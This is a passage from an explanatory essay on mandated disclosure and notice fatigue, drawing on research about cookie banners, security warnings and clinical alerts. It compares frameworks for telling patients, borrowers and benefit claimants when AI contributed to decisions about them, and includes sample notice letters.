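Ben-Shahar and Schneider also blame the incentives of lawmakers and of the companies that write the disclosures. A legislature can respond to a scandal by requiring a notice, which costs the government almost nothing and offends few people. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015) urges policymakers to decide which problems need regulation and then work out what would help. For faulty scan software, that might mean requiring the hospital to test it.

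### What the critics leave out

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that the two professors overreach and ignore many cases where disclosure seems to work. Bubb's review, subtitled "Why the Optimal Architecture of Disclosure Remains TBD", is more cautious.

A simple disclosure can change what people do if it reaches them at the right time. In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2011) worked with a chain of shops that make small, expensive loans. Some customers received their cash in an envelope showing how the fees would add up in dollars if they took three months to repay. Over the next four months, they borrowed about 11% less than customers who received a plain envelope. The effect was modest, but it came from adding a few numbers to an envelope, after customers had already seen the loan's interest rate in the required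 paperwork.

Disclosure can also change what companies do. Since 2006, US food labels have had to list trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease. Many manufacturers changed their recipes, which helped even people who never read the labels. Vesper and colleagues (2012), of the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found that the level of trans fats in white adults' blood fell by 58% between 2000 and 2009. Labeling was not the only cause, because some cities also restricted trans fats in restaurants during that period.

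Restaurant hygiene grades are another famous success that looks doubtful. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display them in 1998, and Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning then fell by about 20%. Using more data, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found no evidence that the grades had reduced illness, and traced the apparent improvement to a salmonella outbreak that had affected southern California.

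Finally, the person who uses a disclosure needn't be the person it is about. Most of the Idaho claimants would have learned little from the formula that set their budgets, but their lawyers examined it and showed that it was unreliable. A lawyer or journalist looking for a fault won't skip a document because she has seen others like it. This is a good reason to publish details of AI systems, but it doesn't mean that every patient's letter needs a notice.

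Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is therefore more persuasive against a routine statement that a lender uses AI than against a letter telling an applicant why he was refused a loan. He gets few such letters, and each is about his own application and arrives when he wants to know what went wrong.

### Cookie banners

Europeans often see consent notices online. EU law requires websites to get consent for most cookies, the small files that let companies track people, and websites usually ask through a banner. The privacy campaign group noyb says in *Kill the Cookie Banner!* that up to 90% of people click "yes", although only about 3% want companies to track them. These are a campaign's figures, but field experiments also show a wide gap between what people click and what they would choose unprompted.

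Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, varied the cookie banners shown to more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors were more likely to accept tracking when they had a yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Highlighted buttons and pre-ticked boxes also had a large effect on visitors' choices. The researchers estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would agree to cookies from outside companies if every box started unticked.

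Nouwens and colleagues (2020) ran a smaller experiment with 40 people for *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*. Removing the "reject" button from the first page of a consent banner raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. They also examined banners on 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met the minimum legal requirements they tested.

These experiments varied the banner's design, not how many banners people had already seen. They show that a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of fatigue, since a company can get a high rate by hiding the reject button.

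Even so, the European Commission has used fatigue to justify changing the rules. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes the Commission's aim to "limit consent fatigue". According to a recital in the Council of the EU's June 2026 draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, websites often ask again each time a person who refused comes back, so some people consent just to stop the requests. This is closest to resignation, because the person has read the banner and knows what she wants but has to click on every visit to refuse and only once to accept.

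The Commission proposed that people could set their preference once, in their browser, and that most websites would have to respect it. The member states have rejected this, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Rijo reports that under the mandate they agreed in October, websites would instead not need consent for cookies with any of six purposes, such as counting visitors or measuring advertisements matched only to the page. Websites would also have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again, whereas the Commission had proposed six months and Germany wanted three.

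Suppose a woman regularly visits 50 websites that want to track her, and refuses every time. If each site had to wait four months before asking again, she could still see 150 banners a year. With a six-month wait, she would see 100. A browser setting would remove nearly all of them except those on news sites, which the Commission wanted to exempt. noyb expects Europeans to keep making "billions of clicks per year" because of the Council's choice.

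An AI notice usually doesn't require a click, so patients don't have to give in and accept it. But that also makes the notice easier to ignore.

### Security warnings

Researchers have measured habituation more directly with computer and phone warnings. Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people who saw the same warnings repeatedly over a five-day working week. Participants' attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly overnight. It fell much less when the warnings' appearance changed.

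The researchers then ran a three-week experiment in which people installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about what each app could access. People became less likely to heed the standard warnings as the weeks passed, but those who saw warnings with a changing design stayed more careful. The content was equally important in both groups, so overload or resignation can't easily explain the difference.

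But people don't ignore every kind of familiar warning. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Firefox users clicked past about a tenth of the warnings about malicious software and fake websites. Users clicked past 70.2% of warnings about insecure connections in Chrome, but only a third in Firefox. The browsers presented these warnings differently, and warnings about insecure connections are often false alarms. People seem to keep paying attention to warnings that are usually right and that they can act on.

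A notice that software helped read a scan has neither advantage. It doesn't indicate that anything is wrong, and the patient often can't act on it. A hospital could keep changing the notice's design, but that would draw her attention away from the rest of the letter, including the result.

### Alerts that doctors override

Doctors also get too many notices. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the system may warn her about an allergy or a clash with another drug, and she can override the warning. Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied 157,483 such alerts to doctors treating outpatients and found that the doctors overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about 53% appropriate, so many of the alerts weren't worth following.

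Ancker and colleagues (2017) followed 112 primary-care clinicians who received computer reminders during appointments, to find out why doctors stop responding. With each extra reminder in an appointment, a clinician became 30% less likely to accept one. At that rate, a clinician who accepted 20 of every 100 reminders would accept 14 with one more per appointment, and about 10 with two more. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones about the same patient.

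However, the researchers found no steady decline in responses to a newly introduced reminder over time. The number of reminders in an appointment, and how many were repeats, seemed to matter more than how long clinicians had been receiving them. If patients react the same way, a hospital would do more good by cutting the number of notices per visit than by replacing an old notice with a new one. But patients may react differently because they visit less often and have no duty to respond.

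### What happens with labels on AI content?

The closest direct evidence on AI notices comes from labels on online images and text. These labels affect people who notice them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. A research review in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding a label didn't significantly change how much people said they would engage with the content.

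Labels can also mislead people about content without a label. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people to judge true and false news posts, each with a picture made by a person or by AI. Labelling the AI pictures made people less likely to believe the claims that came with them, whether true or false. It also made people more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made pictures. They seem to have relied on the label instead of asking whether the claim was true.

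Earlier research on warnings about false news found a similar problem. When some stories have a warning, people tend to trust the rest more, because they assume someone has checked them.

California's law on AI-written messages could lead patients to assume that a person wrote any message without a disclaimer. Suppose AI drafts ten letters to a patient and a clinician reads eight of them. The law requires a disclaimer only on the other two, so the patient might reasonably conclude that a person wrote the eight. Her mistake would be harmless if the clinician read each draft carefully, but less so if the clinician only glanced at it.

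A hospital could reduce this risk by labelling every letter, including those that a person wrote. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), researchers labelled both human and AI-generated faces, and found no evidence that people could reliably tell the two apart by looking at the faces alone. They note that nobody has tested whether labelling human-made content would make people less confident about unlabelled content. Labelling everything would also produce more notices, which could increase fatigue.

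This evidence is very limited. The experiments concern online content, not diagnoses, loans or benefits, and none appears to have followed people through months of AI labels. People probably pay less attention to AI notices over time, as they do with security warnings, but there is hardly any direct evidence of how quickly this happens or whether it differs between routine and frightening letters. A hospital could find out by including the same notice in patients' letters for a year and asking different groups after the first, fifth and tenth letters whether they remember it.

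### Six notices in one visit

Suppose a hospital tells patients about every use of AI. A patient would get six notices if AI booked her appointment, took notes while she talked to the doctor, analysed her chest scan, suggested a diagnosis, explained her blood results and ordered a repeat prescription. Yam and colleagues' survey covered these six tasks, and a majority of Americans wanted to be told about each.

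The Pew Research Center (2026) asked 1,737 people about six tasks, one at a time, without mentioning how many notices a visit might involve. The results don't show that most people want to be told about all six. Only 56% wanted to be told about scheduling, so at most 56% can have said yes to every task, and the published percentages don't rule out that nobody did.

Six is also a low count. If the software explains ten blood results and orders three prescriptions, and the hospital sends a notice each time, she gets 17.

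With 1,000 visits like hers a day, even six notices per visit would mean 6,000 notices. In the earlier invented figures, software changed the radiologist's decision for 8 of every 1,000 patients, so only one notice in 750 would go with a scan result that the software had changed. A woman who made four such visits a year would get 24 notices annually and wait an average of about 31 years for that one. The software might change other parts of her care more often, but it would be understandable if she had stopped reading the notices by then.

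The hospital could instead give her one form per visit that lists all six uses. She would get 4 notices a year rather than 24, which should reduce habituation, but each would be longer and so more likely to overload her.

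## Who should be told what, and when?

To avoid sending each patient six notices per visit, a hospital can choose among four options for each AI tool: say nothing, post a general notice on its website or wall, tell each patient what the software did in her care, or ask for her consent.

Kusterbeck reports that Kenneth Iserson, an emergency physician, thinks patients need to know whenever AI contributes to a clinical decision, including triage, and that a line in the treatment consent form is usually enough. A 2025 Italian law similarly requires disclosure whenever AI plays a part in a patient's care, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*. But the woman with the chest scan would learn very little about her scan from a line that covers every use of AI, and most other proposals would vary the notice depending on the tool.

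### Harm and agency

Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu published the best-known of these proposals in the medical journal JAMA. They cover only tools that a person oversees, because autonomous AI is still rare in health care, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025). They think disclosing every tool would be impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode their trust (Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*). Mello summarises their framework as "Ask, tell, or neither?" in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*. It has two factors.

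One factor is the risk of physical harm, which depends on how risky the tool is, how likely its errors are to reach patients, and how severe the harm could be. Suppose software drafts 1,000 messages to patients and gets 50 wrong. If doctors catch 45 of those, five reach patients. A wrong appointment time is a nuisance, but a wrong dose could be dangerous.

The other factor is whether the patient can act on the information, for example by opting out or changing her behaviour to protect herself. Mello includes a sample consent form for an ambient scribe, which records an appointment and writes the doctor's notes. A scribe is unlikely to injure anyone, but a patient can easily refuse it, and the doctor can type the notes instead.

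When a hospital does tell patients about a tool, Mello lists six things to include:

- that it uses AI;
- what the tool does;
- roughly how the tool works, including the clinician's role;
- why the hospital thinks it improves care;
- how the hospital monitors it, including for different groups of patients;
- any choice the patient has.

### Five criteria instead of two

A year earlier, *An Ethically Supported Framework for Determining Patient Notification and Informed Consent Practices* (Rose and Shapiro, 2024) sorted tools into the same three groups using five criteria: how autonomous the AI is, how far it departs from standard practice, whether patients deal with it directly, how much clinical risk it adds, and how burdensome notice or consent would be. Hospital administrators, the paper's main audience, score each tool to find out how much consent it needs (Ohio University's *Heritage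 College of Osteopathic Medicine researcher tackles ethics of AI* (2024)).

Rose told Kusterbeck that software that only gives clinicians information is much like the decision aids they already use. If the software makes decisions by itself or suggests a significant change to the treatment plan, she would ask for formal consent in advance. If the patient's care does not change, the hospital may not need to tell the patient.

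That last rule works poorly when software wrongly leaves a scan unmarked and the radiologist sends the patient home. Her care appears unchanged, even though the software may be the reason she was sent home.

### Four tools

The table shows where four common tools would probably end up if a hospital applied each set of criteria itself.

| Tool | Mello, Char and Xu | Rose and Shapiro |
|---|---|---|
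| Scheduling assistant | No individual notice | No notice, unless patients talk to it |
| Sepsis alert | No individual notice, because patients can't act on it | Notice, because the clinical risk is high |
| Mammogram read with AI | Notice, or consent if the clinic offers a reading without AI | Notice, or consent if AI replaces a radiologist |
| AI-drafted message | Notice, because the patient can call and check | Notice, or consent if nobody reviews the message |

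The scheduling assistant is the easiest case, provided it only finds a free slot. If it also decides who needs to be seen first, a mistake could delay urgent care, and both frameworks would treat it more strictly. The law may require more than either framework. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, which would cover a scheduling chatbot.

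If staff spent five minutes discussing AI with each of 100,000 women having mammograms, they would need about 8,300 hours, or roughly five full-time jobs. A sentence in the invitation letter adds almost no work and leaves women time to ask for another reading.

What patients should be told depends mostly on how much the AI contributed. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* suggests that patients may not need individual notice of software that only corrects the grammar of text a clinician has approved, but do need it for a chatbot or a personal estimate of surgical risk.

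### Why they disagree about the sepsis alert

Mello describes a hypothetical patient, Mr Park, who is recovering from surgery. Software checks 60 facts in his record every 15 minutes and alerts his nurse if it estimates his risk of sepsis at 25% or more. His vital signs are unusual to begin with, the software never sends an alert, and he dies.

The risk of harm is very high, so Rose and Shapiro's criteria favour telling Mr Park about the alert. But he couldn't have switched it off, and would have gained nothing by doing so, since it was more accurate than the method it replaced. Mello and her colleagues' approach therefore gives little reason to tell him. The hospital could still ask his family to call a nurse if he seems confused or short of breath, and that advice would work just as well without mentioning AI.

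The underlying disagreement is about whether information has value when a patient can't use it. Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, think it does. They surveyed and interviewed members of patient advisory councils at nine hospital sites in one network. On a five-point scale, average agreement was 4.48 that all patients should be informed about how AI is used in their care, but only 3.33 that they should be able to opt out. These scores show that someone can want to know about the use of AI without wanting to be able to opt out. But there were only about 20 participants, nearly all white and most with degrees, so the averages are weak evidence about patients in general.

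Stein and colleagues would therefore give at least a general notice for every tool and ask for consent for the riskiest. Between these they add *assent*, where the clinician mentions the tool and uses it only if the patient agrees, but need not fully discuss risks and alternatives. They put the ambient scribe at this level. They would also treat a tool more strictly if clinicians tend to approve its output automatically, because a doctor's signature then offers less protection.

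In the focus groups for *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, patient advocates and ethicists generally wanted patients to be told at the point of care when AI is used, including for messages, while physicians worried about overwhelming patients and adding paperwork. One bioinformatician asked whether a surgeon should need permission for each type of suture. That is a good argument against letting patients choose their doctor's tools, but a surgeon can still tell a patient which suture she will use without offering a choice. Hospital leaders hadn't settled the matter by September 2026, when Mass General Brigham's chief health information officer debated it with the head of K Health and a cardiologist from a federal research agency (Bruce, 2026, *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?*).

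### Timing, audience and detail

Both frameworks were designed for hospitals, and a test of physical harm is of little use to a lender. A lender could instead ask how much an applicant stands to lose. The question about agency is easy to apply outside hospitals, because a refused borrower can correct his file and a benefit claimant can appeal.

Early notice suits the person having the scan, and Stein and colleagues' interviewees wanted to hear about AI well before any stressful or urgent moment. The borrower and the claimant mainly need reasons, which can only be given after the decision. An institution can also give both notice and reasons, as Colorado's new law requires lenders to do.

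A lender could write only to the people it refuses. If it refuses 34 of 1,000 applicants, it sends 34 letters instead of 1,000 and still reaches most of those with something to contest, though it misses borrowers who got a loan on worse terms. A hospital shouldn't write only to patients whose scans are flagged, because it would miss those wrongly told that their scans are clear.

People also want different amounts of detail. One patient in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said of his doctor's AI, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me", while another wanted to know that AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. Telling patients only when they ask suits the first man, but the second might never ask, because he might not know AI was used.

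Layered notice is a reasonable compromise. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes one sentence saying that AI will assist and a human remains responsible, then a 30-second label with the tool's main limits, then a link to more. The clinician also asks the patient to repeat the main points in their own words. The exchange takes 60 to 90 seconds, or 20 to 30 minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. For low-risk tools, the doctor could say the sentence and leave the rest to a leaflet.

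A notice is much more useful when it offers patients an alternative, but staff need time to provide one. If 5% of 1,000 scan patients ask for another reading and each takes ten minutes, a radiologist needs just over eight hours. A hospital that can't spare that time should notify patients rather than ask for consent, because consent without a way to opt out is only a procedure, as *AI-driven high-risk pregnancy prediction* argues about risk scores. Sometimes a partial alternative is enough, such as when a patient objects only to her details leaving the hospital. Temsah and colleagues want doctors to tell patients when this happens.

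### Three notices and a bad one

A good notice says what the software did, who made the decision, and what the person can do now. The woman with the chest scan might get this with her result:

> Software marked a possible problem on your chest scan. Dr Lee, a radiologist, then examined the whole scan and decided that you need a second one. You can have another radiologist read your scan without the software by calling 555-0142 within 14 days. The extra reading is free and will not delay your second scan.

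This covers four of Mello's six items. The other two, the hospital's checks on the software and the evidence that it improves care, can go on a web page for anyone who wants them.

The borrower's letter can include a counterfactual explanation:

> We have refused your car loan. A computer program gave you 590 points, and you needed 620. No employee reviewed your application. You lost points because you owe $1,700 on a card with a $2,000 limit, and because that account is less than two years old. If you had owed $1,600, you would have passed. If these facts are wrong, or you want a person to review your application, reply by 30 June.

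A US lender would have to add the name of its federal supervisor and a statement about discrimination. It could put both below the reasons.

The home-care claimant should get her letter before the cut takes effect:

> On 1 May we plan to reduce your home care from 40 hours a week to 30. We used a formula to work out the new hours from your assessment on 3 March. The assessor recorded that you now need less help with washing and dressing, and this accounts for all ten hours. Ana Ruiz, a caseworker, approved the change. If the assessment is wrong, or the formula leaves out something you need, you can call 555-0167 by 20 April to ask for a hearing. You will keep your 40 hours until we decide. We can provide a free helper.

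This notice separates the assessor's answers from the formula, so the claimant can challenge either. It also names a caseworker, Ruiz, which would mislead the claimant if Ruiz had no power to change the result.

Now compare this one:

> We may use advanced technologies, including artificial intelligence, in connection with your care.

The sentence would probably satisfy Colorado's rule for hospitals, and a hospital could print it on every letter without it ever being false. But it isn't useful to a patient, who still doesn't know whether the hospital used AI on her scan, what the AI did, whether a doctor checked it, or whom to call.

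### Would good governance make notice unnecessary?

A hospital might reply that it should spend its effort on the software instead of the letters. For risk alerts, scan prioritisation and message drafting, *From Algorithm to Bedside* recommends local testing, compulsory human review, records that auditors can check, monitoring of different patient groups, and a way to report errors. *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* proposes that a research ethics committee approve new uses. Its example is a chatbot that takes patients through consent for surgery. Staff might review every conversation at first and later only the difficult ones.

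These measures protect even patients who never open their letters. Suppose a sepsis alert misses 20 of every 100 cases, and the hospital adjusts it for people recovering from surgery so that it misses 12. Eight more patients get a timely warning, and a notice is unlikely to do as much. Spector-Bagdady and London compare such decisions to sterile practice in the operating theatre, which doesn't depend on each patient's consent. Another danger is that a notice could be used to avoid blame.

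But notice serves different purposes from governance. Hurley, Lang and Kostick-Quenet (2025), in *Patient Consent and The Right to Notice and Explanation of AI Systems*, list three: to tell patients about their care, to educate them and build trust, and to meet the standards of informed consent. Testing the software achieves none of these directly, and it wouldn't catch a mistake in one person's file, such as an assessor mishearing the home-care claimant's answer about washing.

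Governance also depends on institutions that may do it badly. The Greenwall Foundation notes a warning from Cohen and his co-authors that many rural hospitals may be unable to afford an independent bias audit. Telling patients that AI contributed to a scan can help, because they can then report errors that nobody would otherwise see, as *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* points out.

Patients can help govern tools like the sepsis alert, where a notice would give each patient little to act on. Mello and her colleagues want hospitals to be open about the AI they use even when they don't tell each patient, and Mello suggests consulting a diverse group of patients about particular tools (Stanford Law School's *Navigating Transparency and Trust With AI in Health Care*). Such a group could ask how often the alert misses people who have just had surgery, before the hospital relies on it for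 someone like Mr Park.
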